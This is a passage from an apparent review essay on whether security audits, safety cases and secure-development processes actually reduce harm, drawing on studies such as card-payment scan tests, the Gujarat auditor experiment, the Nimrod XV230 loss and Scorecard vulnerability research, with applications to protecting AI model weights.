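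All four experts had seen auditors use standards as line-by-line checklists, although people who write standards often object that they never meant them that way. This strict use is unsurprising because violations can bring large fines, up to $1 million a day under the grid standard.

Standards also go out of date. Nearly half of the tax publication's issues were in a single section, which the IRS had copied from guidance that the US standards agency NIST had since updated twice. Stevens and colleagues tried to tell the IRS about the problems nine times in three months and received only automatic replies. The organisations that keep public lists of software flaws turned them away because a standard isn't software. The card industry's council was more receptive, and extended its safeguards to the whole network in the draft of its standard's next version.

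Organisations often notice on their own that compliance leaves gaps. Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022), in *Above and Beyond*, surveyed 40 security professionals in six US sectors that provide essential services. Only ten thought compliance programmes were enough for even baseline security, and 37 said their employers did more than they believed the rules required. Common additions included multi-factor authentication, regular reviews of who has access to what, and searches for intruders who might already be inside.

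This is some evidence against the view that organisations stop trying once they comply, but it isn't strong. The researchers recruited partly through personal contacts, and people who volunteer for a survey about exceeding requirements probably work in places that exceed them. The extra measures also had problems. Organisations often adopted them after an incident or because an executive asked, and participants complained of unproven products, too much information, and measures that nobody kept up to date. The researchers recommended that standards include guidance on managing and auditing the extra measures, which would make them more like compliance requirements.

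### The faulty shop that passed inspection

Even when a standard covers a flaw, the people checking may miss it. Online merchants that take card payments must pass a quarterly scan, in which a security company's software probes their website for weaknesses. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) tested these scans on an online shop built with 35 deliberate flaws. An outside scan could in principle detect 29 of the flaws, and the card industry's rules required merchants to fix 26 of those.

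The researchers ordered scans from six companies, four of which the card industry's council had approved. They fixed only what each company told them to fix, then had the shop scanned again to see whether it would pass.

All six companies certified the shop while it still had major flaws. The best detected 21 of the 29 flaws and passed the shop with seven remaining, all of which the rules required the shop to fix. The worst, which the council had not approved, detected seven and passed the shop with 25 remaining.

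Some of these failures are excusable. None of the six companies detected the two flaws that let an attacker type database commands into the shop's login pages, but such flaws are hard to find from outside. The researchers also tried four general-purpose website scanners, and only one found either flaw. All six companies did notice that the shop's database accepted connections from anywhere on the internet. The council's guidelines recommend an automatic failure for this, but four of the companies passed the shop anyway, which technical difficulty can't explain.

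Six companies is a small sample, and two of them used the same scanning system. The tools may also have improved since the original conference paper came out in 2019.

The researchers then ran 17 gentler checks on 1,203 real websites that took card payments, and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them. This figure is more striking than the result from the planted flaws, but it is weaker evidence. The researchers assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan, because banks demand one, but could not confirm it. Much of the 86% also came from a fairly technical fault: 63% of sites loaded code from other sites without verifying it. Only 14% allowed sensitive information to travel unencrypted, and 5% exposed a database to the internet.

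Even a perfect scanner would check only a small part of the standard. Merchants report on most of the rest themselves, in a questionnaire. Rahaman and colleagues found that a scanner could verify the answers to 31 of the 340 questions in the longest version. Only merchants with more than about a million card transactions a year might need an on-site audit. For everyone else, the assurance consists of a scan and the merchant's own answers. A merchant that lies on the questionnaire faces no obvious legal penalty, although the card companies may fine it if a breach later exposes the lie.

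To be approved, a scanning company must scan a test site for the council and find the flaws there. The council told Rahaman and colleagues that it keeps changing the test so that companies can't game it. The shop's results suggest that a company can pass this test and still be poor at finding flaws elsewhere, or find them and not insist that the merchant fix them.

### What an honest audit costs the auditor

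Scanning companies also have a commercial reason to be lenient, because a company that fails merchants risks losing them to one that will pass them. In eWEEK's *Security Experts* (2007), the technology chief of an approved scanning company said some customers disputed the severity of its findings because they needed to pass. The company sent them to a competitor it expected to be more lenient.

Auditors for ISO 27001 and SOC 2 face the same temptation, because the companies they audit choose and pay them. Suppose a client pays its auditor $20,000 a year and will stay for another five years if it passes, but leave if it fails. Failing the client would cost the auditor $100,000 in fees. If a false pass has a 1% chance of destroying the auditor's $2 million business, its expected cost is only $20,000, so the auditor makes more money by passing the client dishonestly. If a regulator rechecked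 one report in five and caught every false one among them, the expected cost of a false pass would be $400,000, far more than the fees it would save.

Most auditors presumably care about more than money. But a client who needs to pass can shop around for one who doesn't, and that auditor will win more business than the others.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best test of this problem comes from outside security. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an outside auditor, whom the factory hires and pays. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the sample, would have cost about 40,000, so at least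 some auditors were evidently inventing readings.

The researchers worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept hiring their own auditors. The researchers made four changes for the other half:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever the auditors reported.
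3. They had independent engineering colleges make unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks. They called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, they paid for accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

To check how honest the old system was, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants that still hired their own auditors. For particles from boiler chimneys, one of the air pollutants measured, the auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had reported 73% of their readings as just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. An auditor who makes up a number has good reason to choose one just below the limit,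 because an unusually clean plant might attract attention.

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%, but readings still clustered just below the limit more than they should have.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new system applied. The improvement therefore probably did not come from better auditors joining the scheme. The finding is also evidence against the view that honesty depends mainly on an organisation's culture, since each firm's culture was presumably the same under both systems.

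The factories also responded. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). This modest fall came mostly from the dirtiest plants, and it shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

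The reason may be that the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the pollution limit. A plant slightly above the limit had little to fear from an honest report, so honest audits reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was ready to act on them.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when payment for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had some effect of its own. But they had not randomised its timing, so something else that changed at the start of that year may have caused the jump.

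### Delve and LiteLLM

Delve is a start-up that helps AI companies pass audits, using AI to automate preparation for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and similar assessments. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, it had raised money at a valuation of $300 million and said in January 2026 that it had more than 1,000 customers. In March, an anonymous author who claimed to work for one of those customers published a report alleging that Delve used "certification mills" to approve compliance reports that nobody had properly verified. TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026) also describes accusations that Delve generated fake data and misled customers about whether they complied.

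Delve denied the allegations on 20 March and said its templates were "starting points only". Companies like Delve normally supply templates, and a customer might reasonably use one to lay out the minutes of a security meeting. The template becomes false evidence if the customer gives it to an auditor as the record of a meeting that never took place.

By 9 April the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had quietly dropped Delve, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). This was a business decision, not a legal finding, and the fraud accusations remain disputed. AICPA is looking into anonymous allegations, presumably the same ones, but its members are the accountants who sign the reports, not vendors like Delve.

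LiteLLM, one of Delve's customers, makes open-source software that developers use to reach different companies' AI models. The software had up to 3.4 million downloads a day. In March 2026, malware got into it. ThreatCluster's *LiteLLM Malware Incident Exposes Compliance Issues with Delve* reports that the malware arrived through a dependency, which is other software that LiteLLM relied on, and stole login credentials to reach further systems. A researcher discovered the malware only because a bug in it crashed his computer, and TechCrunch reported that this probably happened within hours. On 25 March, LiteLLM's website was still advertising the SOC 2 and ISO 27001 credentials it had obtained through Delve.

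The malware is not evidence that the credentials were worthless, because even an honest audit might not have prevented this attack. An honest auditor would have asked how LiteLLM managed its suppliers and software updates, and might have examined a few past changes, but would not have inspected the update that carried the malware, which probably didn't exist yet. Precautions such as waiting a few days before installing new versions of other people's software might have helped, but a company could probably earn both credentials honestly without taking them.

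The accusations against Delve would matter just as much if nobody had attacked LiteLLM. If the accusations are true, customers who relied on the reports learned very little about the security of the companies they were buying from, even when that security was excellent.

On 30 March LiteLLM announced that it was leaving Delve. It would get certified again through a competitor, Vanta, and choose an independent auditor itself, according to TechCrunch's *Popular AI gateway startup LiteLLM ditches controversial startup Delve*. This should make the people who judge the evidence more independent of the people who prepare it. But LiteLLM will still choose its auditor and presumably pay for the audit, as the factories in Gujarat did.

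### Is the problem just bad audits?

Defenders of auditing can accept all these examples and still argue that they show only the faults of bad audits. Evidence from Gujarat strongly supports this argument, since the same audit firms became much more truthful when somebody else paid them and checked their work. A critic who concludes from Delve that audits are useless has to explain why better incentives would not help there too.

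This reply doesn't address gaps in the standard. An honest auditor using the tax publication would report that an agency had followed the backup procedure, even though the procedure was incomplete. Defenders of auditing also need a way to identify bad audits before a breach happens. Otherwise they could dismiss any breach as the result of a bad audit.

One way to test security scanning companies is to plant flaws and see whether they find them. Rahaman and colleagues compared six companies this way, paying $1,198 in fees. They could not tell merchants which ones to avoid because some of the companies' terms forbid customers to publish test results. Nobody seems to have tested whether publishing such results would lead to better scans.

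Some safeguards that reformers often recommend look weak on their own. Before the experiment, Gujarat already limited audit firms to three consecutive years at the same plant, required their teams to renew their certification every two years, and allowed the regulator to bar firms that filed inaccurate reports. Nearly a third of readings were still falsely reported as compliant. The threat of losing a licence probably did little to deter false reports because hardly anyone repeated the measurements.

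Another proposal is to stop punishing organisations that report their own problems. The grid expert who advised Stevens and colleagues complained that the regulator fines companies even for weaknesses they find and disclose themselves, so a company that looks harder may pay more. Removing those fines seems sensible, but Stevens and colleagues did not test the idea, and a company might then delay fixing a problem until it was convenient to report it.

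The package of changes in Gujarat therefore has the best evidence behind it. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* describes how the researchers later promoted the findings to Indian government agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency. Parts of the package would transfer easily to security. For example, a second auditor could back-check the two-approver rule for model weights by drawing a fresh sample of requests a few weeks after the first auditor and comparing the results. This would quickly expose an auditor who had invented the evidence.

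Checking access logs would be less informative than a back-check in Gujarat, because a pollution reading measures the harm itself, while an access log records only whether people followed the rule. A surprise penetration test would come closer to measuring the harm. The auditors in the experiment also cost nearly twice as much as those the factories had hired themselves, and the money came from a fund the researchers had raised. A permanent scheme would need somebody else to pay without choosing the auditor.

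## Do required safety processes prevent accidents?

Even an honest audit is useful only if the activities it checks prevent harm. Safety researchers can test whether they do, because injuries, pollution and surgical complications are common enough to count. Their studies suggest that required safety processes can modestly reduce everyday harms. However, inquiries into disasters describe organisations that went through similar processes and still overlooked the danger that killed people.

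### Rules that tell firms to write their own

A regulator who wants cleaner meat can tell plants what equipment to use, or set a limit on bacteria and let them choose the method. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) examines a third approach, in which the regulator requires each firm to analyse its own risks and plan how to control them. Most such rules also require the firm to follow its plan and keep records.

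US meat plants have worked this way since the late 1990s. A plant must chart every stage of processing, find the points where it can control a hazard, and set a limit for each. It must also decide how often to check and what to do when something exceeds the limit. The government prescribes these steps, but the plant chooses the limits. Under ISO 27001, a company similarly assesses its own risks and picks its own controls.

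Coglianese and Lazer think the approach suits problems where harm is hard to measure and where firms differ too much, or change too quickly, for one set of instructions to fit them all. The security of AI developers seems to be such a problem. But the same conditions make it hard for a regulator to tell a good plan from a bad one. The main argument for letting a firm write the plan is that it knows more than the regulator about its own hazards, which also allows it to leave some out. It has little reason to mention a hazard that no inspector would notice and that would be expensive to fix.

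The early results in food were discouraging. Inspectors visited fish processors once a year and looked at one product line. About half the time that line was idle, and they could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most processors' plans still did not comply. Inspectors were always present at meat plants, but they could judge only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was adequate. When the US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat plants in depth, it found significant violations at 44 and unfinished hazard analyses at 42.

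Yet the share of meat samples containing *Salmonella* fell by between 10% and 60%, depending on the product. As with the surgical checklist, harm fell while compliance was poor. Either an incomplete plan is much better than none, or something else made the meat cleaner. Coglianese and Lazer had no comparison group that could settle this, and the 47 plants made up less than 1% of the total.

Two of their other examples show how easily a process can get credit for a trend it may not have caused. Massachusetts said its law on planning to reduce toxic chemicals was at least partly responsible for an 87% fall in toxic emissions, but many nearby states without comparable programmes also did better than the national average. Damage claims in the US chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the first of the two federal rules on chemical accidents dates only from 1992.

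### Toxic chemicals in fourteen states

During the 1990s, 14 US states adopted laws that made factories plan how to reduce their use of toxic chemicals. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used records from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare changes in toxic releases in those states with changes elsewhere.

Coglianese and Nash report in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that plants covered by the laws reduced their releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants did. The covered plants were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by using less of a chemical, rather than treating the waste afterwards.

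This is surprising because the laws required so little. In Massachusetts, a state-authorised planner had to certify each plan, but the factory did not have to carry it out or meet any target (Coglianese and Nash, *Management-Based Strategies*, 2006).

Coglianese and Lazer offer a reason why planning alone might work. Suppose a study of a factory's chemical use costs $20,000 and has a 30% chance of revealing a change worth $50,000 to the company. The expected gain is $15,000, so a sensible manager won't pay for the study. If the law requires the study anyway, the manager has good reason to make any profitable change it reveals.

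I doubt this would work as well for security. Using less solvent saves money, but restricting access to model weights mostly slows researchers down. So a security plan will contain fewer changes that a company would want to make for its own benefit, and more that somebody has to enforce.

Bennear's result has some weaknesses. The factories reported their own releases, a pound of one chemical can be much more harmful than a pound of another, and states that pass such laws may differ from other states in other ways that affect pollution. But a separate analysis of nearly 6,500 plants over 16 years, *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, also found that pollution-prevention programmes reduced releases, by 11% to 15%.

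Other programmes had less effect. Coglianese and Nash describe a survey of 3,200 factories, some of which had adopted environmental management systems because their customers insisted. These factories reported more improvement than others in energy use, recycling and spills, but not in other areas. About 300 metal-finishing firms joined a voluntary US government programme and could show large reductions since 1992, but many of these reductions came before the programme began in 1998. Coglianese and Nash concluded that the effects of such programmes range from clearly positive to nonexistent.

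A small effect may still justify the work a rule requires. One conference participant guessed that industry spent close to 100,000 hours a year on paperwork for a federal rule on chemical accidents. The rule covered more than 15,000 sites, so that guess works out to less than seven hours a year per site.

### Workplaces with a safety certificate

OHSAS 18001, which ISO has since replaced with its own version, was a standard for managing health and safety at work. It is the closest safety equivalent to ISO 27001, and companies were certified to it in much the same way.

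Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined records from certification companies with US government data on injuries. They found that certified workplaces had fewer injuries and illnesses even before certification, and that the number fell another 20% afterward.

The two findings matter to different people. Suppose the average workplace has five injuries a year per 100 workers, while workplaces that seek certification have four before they are certified. If certification cuts injuries by 20%, certified workplaces will have 3.2, which is 36% below the average. A customer looking for a safe supplier can rely on the whole 36%, because the customer doesn't need to know why the supplier is safe. A regulator considering compulsory certification should expect injuries to fall by 20% at most, and probably by less at companies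 that never wanted the certificate.

Selection can also work the other way. Among 5,147 Spanish firms, certification was more common in industries with more accidents and only loosely related to accident rates, so a customer who treated the certificate as a sign of a safe workplace could have been misled.

### Inspections chosen by lottery

Inspections are hard to evaluate because regulators tend to inspect workplaces that already have safety problems. A workplace that has just had unusually many injuries may attract an inspector, and it will probably have fewer the next year whatever the inspector does. If a regulator concentrates on dangerous sites, its inspections can also appear to cause the injuries there.

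Random inspections in California offered a way around this problem. David Levine told a committee of the US Congress that the state's safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection (Levine 2012). *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected.

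Over roughly the four years after the inspection, injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the others, and injury costs fell by 26%. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in injuries runs from about 2% to 16%, so the effect could be small, but it is unlikely to be zero. The researchers found no sign that the inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

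This is the best evidence in the section that outside enforcement prevents harm. But an inspector walks around the workplace and can order the employer to fix a dangerous machine, so it does not show that paperwork prevents harm. It also measures the benefit of one more inspection in a state that already had safety laws, not the benefit of the laws themselves.

All these effects are much smaller than the 92% drop in insurance claims that UK officials credit to Cyber Essentials, which is another reason to doubt that figure.

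### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto an exposed hot pipe, according to *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety*, a 2013 speech by Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review of the accident.

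The Ministry of Defence had commissioned a safety case for the aircraft to identify dangers like this one. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, prepared it with the ministry's Nimrod team, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The consultants' fees exceeded £3 million, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

Haddon-Cave (2009), in *The Nimrod Review*, called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards on its list "open" and 30% "unclassified", meaning nobody had finished assessing them. One of these was the risk of fire around the hot pipe. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that the work was complete. The ministry's team accepted this, and QinetiQ supported the sign-off without checking the work properly.

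The safety case listed the fatal hazard, but three organisations with the expertise to understand it let it through. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who believed this treated the safety case as a document to finish rather than as an investigation.

Thirty years of flying is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. An aircraft type with a 2% chance each year of losing an aircraft to a particular fault would have about a 55% chance of going 30 years without such a loss.

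Haddon-Cave nevertheless thought that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. This is hard to test, but it makes Nimrod an odd example for people who want to abolish safety cases. He made 84 recommendations, many about simplifying procedures and clarifying who was responsible for what. He proposed a single authority to regulate the airworthiness of all military aircraft, reporting directly to a senior official. The government agreed in principle and set one up, according to the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*.

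The review also proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases". In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed problems with the military's safety cases, including their length, obscure language, routine outsourcing, too little input from the people who operated the equipment, and audits that examined only the process. A new name would fix none of these, but it might slightly weaken the assumption of safety. People asked to make the case that an aircraft is safe will look for reasons to call it safe, so asking them to describe its risks would at least make them start by looking for risks.

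### Work that demonstrates safety and work that creates it

Some researchers think Nimrod's paperwork was an extreme form of something normal. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish "safety work", which is what an organisation does to manage safety, from "the safety of work", which means that people don't get hurt. They argue that safety work is mainly a performance. It may prevent injuries, but it also serves other purposes, such as reassuring customers.

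They divide safety work into four kinds. The examples from security below are mine.

| Kind of work | Its purpose | A security example |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Affirming that the organisation values safety | The chief executive tells staff that security comes first |
| Demonstrated | Proving safety to outsiders | Collecting documents for a SOC 2 report |
| Administrative | Setting and following clear rules | Requiring two approvals for access to model weights |
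| Physical | Changing the working environment | Deleting an old copy of the weights |

Only the physical work changes what an attacker can reach without relying on anyone to follow a rule. The other kinds of work can still be useful, since a company that never demonstrates its security may lose its customers, and a rule that people follow can be very effective. But a company risks spending nearly all its effort on the kinds of work that other people can see.

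*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety professionals concentrated on social, demonstrated and administrative work, and often could not say what a task was meant to achieve. When their advice conflicted with line managers' goals, the managers' goals took priority. The study is evidence of how safety staff spend their time, but it does not show that workplaces where they spend it differently have fewer injuries.

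*Smoke Screen Safety*, a blogger's critique, objects that all four kinds leave out the real purpose of safety, helping people deal with risk. This is a reasonable objection to the definitions, but it would not change how anyone tests whether a given activity prevents harm.

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for activities that make people more confident about safety than they should be. Suppose managers think there is an 80% chance that an aircraft is safe, and they commission a review that would approve 98% of safe aircraft and 95% of unsafe ones. Its approval should raise their confidence only to 80.5%. If the review would approve just 20% of unsafe aircraft, its approval should raise their confidence to about 95%. Managers may feel equally reassured by a signed report from either review.

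It is therefore useful to ask, before paying for any audit, how likely it would be to give the same result if security were terrible. For the Nimrod safety case, the same result was apparently very likely however unsafe the aircraft was. A company can measure this likelihood by planting faults and checking whether the audit finds them, as Rahaman and colleagues did with their online shop.

Using experts doesn't remove the problem. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, another 2017 paper, Rae and Alexander note that people are more confident in a risk estimate when it uses experts, combines several opinions or follows a formal method, and they question whether that confidence is justified. The same doubt applies to RAND's lists of controls for resisting state attackers.

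Audits have drawn similar criticism. Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae have studied what accident investigators reported about audits done before the accidents. According to a short summary by Bateman on a safety magazine's forum, Hutchinson's research found that safety audits were poor at detecting weak signals of disaster and served more as a source of comfort. Allford writes in *The process safety audit* that critics explicitly blamed auditing after the 2005 disasters at Texas City in the US and Buncefield in the UK.

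### Accident reports leave out the accidents that didn't happen

Investigators write long reports about accidents, but not about flights that landed safely because an engineer noticed a leak. A researcher who reads only accident reports will therefore find many failed audits and very few successful ones.

Suppose audits halve the risk of an accident. Of 1,000 plants, 900 have audits and a 1% yearly chance of an accident, while 100 have no audits and a 2% chance. In a typical year, the audited plants will have nine accidents and the others will have two. Nine of the eleven accident reports will describe an audit that failed to prevent the accident, and a reader might wrongly conclude that audits are useless or even harmful.

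Accident reports are still good evidence of how a process can fail. The Nimrod review shows in detail how three organisations can each assume that another has done the checking, which injury rates would not reveal. But the reports can't show how often this happens, or whether fewer aircraft would have crashed if nobody had written safety cases.

Rae, Provan and colleagues (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, argue that researchers should study ordinary work instead of accidents. A Danish study, *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts*, did roughly that for certified workplaces. It found that they generally did more to manage safety than uncertified ones, and that their efforts were generally not window dressing. However, one small group of certified workplaces had many procedures but did little actual prevention, and another made considerably less effort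 than uncertified workplaces.

This is roughly what we would expect if the theory describes a real problem that is less common than we would guess from disasters. But the study looked at effort, not injuries, and the small group matters a lot to anyone whose supplier is in it.

### Which processes had real effects?

The favourable studies and the disasters mostly concern different kinds of harm. Injuries and chemical releases happen often enough in factories that managers can see whether a new procedure is helping. Nimrod aircraft flew for decades before a fire destroyed one, and every flight without a fire made the mistaken belief that they were safe look better supported. The US National Academies note that the effect of management rules on catastrophic risk can be difficult to measure. A 20% drop in ordinary injuries is weak evidence that these rules prevent disasters, although nobody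 has shown that they fail to.

Security involves both common and rare harms. Stolen passwords and infected laptops are common enough for a company to learn from, and a required process might well reduce them by 10% or 20%. The theft of model weights is more like the Nimrod fire, because years without a known theft will reassure people whether or not the defences work.

Where required processes reduced harm, an outsider often checked more than the paperwork. California's inspectors visited the workplace. Boston's Charles River became cleaner after the US government set a public goal for it, and researchers who studied the project gave much of the credit to the inspections and enforcement that followed. The pollution auditors in Gujarat reported more truthfully when somebody repeated their readings. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, but this was not enough because the adviser did too little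 checking of its own. The National Academies observe that regulators tend to combine management rules with rules aimed at particular dangers, so that they don't rely entirely on a firm's own plan.

Measuring the harm also seems to help. Factories in Bennear's study had to report how many pounds of each chemical they released, and government laboratories tested meat for *Salmonella*. Measurement is less useful if nobody can check it. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* found that the effect of prevention programmes on reported releases depended on whether regulators could verify those releases. An AI company can't count thefts of its weights in the same way, but it can produce a substitute by commissioning several penetration tests a year and recording how far the testers get and how long it takes anyone to notice them.

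Evidence on giving people the authority to stop unsafe work is more limited. Nurses in Michigan's catheter project had this authority, but the project changed several other things at once. HSSIB's *Culture follows structure*, a post by England's health safety investigators, argues that aviation, nuclear power and rail cut harm dramatically by making safety management a legal requirement, with named senior leaders responsible for it. Those industries' technology also improved over the same decades, and the post's argument has no comparison group.

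There are still good reasons to think the authority of safety staff matters. If managers' goals usually override their advice, as Provan and colleagues found, discovering a hazard will often change nothing. A security team that finds an unprotected copy of the model weights the day before a product launch needs to be able to delay the launch, or at least reach someone who can.

Counting formal stoppages can mislead a company about whether its staff's authority to stop work is effective. The title of Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, suggests that people may be choosing how to carry on more than whether to stop. For example, an engineer worried about a launch might quietly move the weights to a safer server and let the launch go ahead. The count would show that nobody had used their authority, even though the engineer had used it to prevent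 a theft.

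## Do secure-development processes produce safer software?

Software companies can test whether a required process improves their products by counting the vulnerabilities people find in them. Vulnerabilities are much more common than data thefts. Counts have often fallen after companies adopted such processes, but it is hard to tell how much of the decline the processes caused. The clearest improvement came from switching to programming languages that make a common kind of mistake very difficult.

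### What the processes prescribe

In early 2002 Microsoft stopped most work on Windows for about two months so that its developers could look for security flaws. It later turned what it had learned into the Security Development Lifecycle, which it made compulsory for most of its products in 2004. This process adds security tasks to each stage of a project:

1. Developers take security training.
2. The team sets security requirements, including which flaws are serious enough to block a release.
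3. Engineers draw up a threat model, which describes what an attacker might want and how they could get it.
4. Developers avoid functions that often cause errors, and run tools that search the code for common mistakes.
5. Testers attack the program, for example by fuzzing it, which means feeding it huge numbers of malformed inputs to see whether it crashes.
6. Security staff carry out a final review before release.
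7. After release, the team fixes flaws that people report and looks for the same mistake elsewhere.

In the third step, engineers have to use a security mindset on a schedule. An auditor can easily confirm that a threat model exists, but needs some of the same mindset to judge whether it is good.

The US government's counterpart is NIST's Secure Software Development Framework. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft update, sorts the framework's practices into four groups: preparing the organisation, protecting the software from tampering, producing software with few vulnerabilities, and responding to the remaining ones. The framework recommends practices without prescribing how to carry them out, and leaves each company to define terms such as "well-secured" and "qualified person". The draft says the intention is "not to create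 a checklist to follow", but government suppliers have had to attest on a form to practices taken from the framework, which is likely to turn it into one.

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) added tasks that protect model weights. It recommends that developers allow only indirect access to the weights, store them separately from training data, monitor them continuously, and consider preventing all human access. Depending on the risk, further protections include encryption, approval by several people, and computers with no network connection. But the supplement excludes the deployment and operation of AI systems, so a company could follow it and still neglect the copies of the weights it uses to serve customers.

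### Fewer flaws in Windows

Microsoft published before-and-after figures to show that its process worked. It counted 119 vulnerabilities in Windows XP in the first year after its 2001 release. The count for Windows Vista, the first version of Windows to go through the whole process, was 45% lower, at 66 in the first year after release. For its database product SQL Server, the count over three years fell 91%, from 34 in the 2000 version to 3 in the 2005 version.

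These falls are large, and the process probably contributed to them. But Microsoft chose the products and had no comparison group. Fewer people used Vista in its first year than Microsoft had hoped, which gave attackers less reason to study it. However, many more researchers were looking for flaws in 2007 than in 2001, which would make Vista look worse. The counts also leave out flaws that nobody reported.

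Microsoft now fixes more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a typical year. This doesn't show that its secure-development process stopped working, because the company has many more products than it used to and many more people looking for flaws in them. The number of vulnerabilities found in a company's products also doesn't measure how well it protects its own systems. In 2023, for example, attackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read customers' email.

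### Do higher-scoring projects have fewer flaws?

Researchers can make larger comparisons with open-source software because anyone can read its code. OpenSSF Scorecard is an automated tool that checks open-source projects for signs of good security practice. It runs 18 checks, such as whether somebody reviews changes before they are accepted, and scores each from 0 to 10. The total score is an average weighted toward the checks its makers consider more important.

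Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022) found in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* that packages (reusable pieces of software) with higher security-practice scores had more reported vulnerabilities, the opposite of what they expected. Among the 2,422 packages studied, each extra point was associated with about half an additional vulnerability, although scores explained only 4% of the variation.

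Popularity could explain this, since the packages averaged 72 million downloads a year and people look harder for flaws in widely used software. The researchers also compared current practices with every vulnerability ever reported, so some projects may have improved their practices because of those reports.

Another problem is that the study included only packages with at least one known vulnerability, about one in 400 of those with scores. Suppose 100 of 1,000 careful packages have known vulnerabilities, averaging three each, and 200 of 1,000 careless ones do, averaging two each. The careful packages have 300 vulnerabilities in total and the careless ones have 400. But a researcher who leaves out packages without known vulnerabilities will compare averages of three and two and conclude that care makes packages less secure.

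Zahan and Williams (2025) corrected much of this in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*. They studied 146,951 projects from npm, a large collection of JavaScript packages, including projects with no known vulnerabilities. They counted the vulnerabilities open at the time in each project and its dependencies, and adjusted for the project's age, size, downloads, contributors and number of dependencies. This time, higher scores were associated with fewer vulnerabilities.

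The size of the effect is unclear. Zahan and Williams interpret their result as 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities for each extra point. However, the type of model they used normally works on a logarithmic scale, where the same coefficient would mean about 75% fewer vulnerabilities per point.

The result may also be partly circular. One of Scorecard's checks is whether a project has open vulnerabilities, which is what the researchers were trying to predict. They don't appear to have removed this check from the total score. Several other checks give no result for most npm projects. If the usual weights apply to the remaining checks, a project with no open vulnerabilities would score about 1.3 points more than an otherwise identical project with ten or more, a big difference when about 90% of projects score below 3.6.

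The results for individual practices avoid this circularity, but some of the practices may be signs of careful developers rather than causes of safer software. Projects that declared a licence had fewer vulnerabilities than similar projects that did not, and declaring one was among the five practices that best predicted the number of vulnerabilities. A licence sets the terms for using code and can't prevent a flaw in it, so it is probably a sign of careful developers.

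Code review is meant to prevent flaws, but it was associated with more vulnerabilities, even after the researchers matched similar projects. They suggest this is because review helps people find flaws. That is plausible, but testing it would require knowing who found each flaw and whether it was there before the project began reviewing changes.

The study is better evidence about keeping software up to date than about writing it well, because a project's open vulnerabilities can all be in code it didn't write. Even on updating, the evidence is mixed. In the smaller group of projects with data on how long they took to replace vulnerable dependencies, higher-scoring projects were faster in an ordinary regression but about 75 days slower after matching.

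### Three attacks and the advice that might have stopped them

Another way to judge a framework is to ask whether its advice would have helped against real attacks. Hamer, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Chain*, did this for three well-known cases:

- Attackers got into the company SolarWinds and altered the system that assembled its software. Thousands of customers installed the result in 2020.
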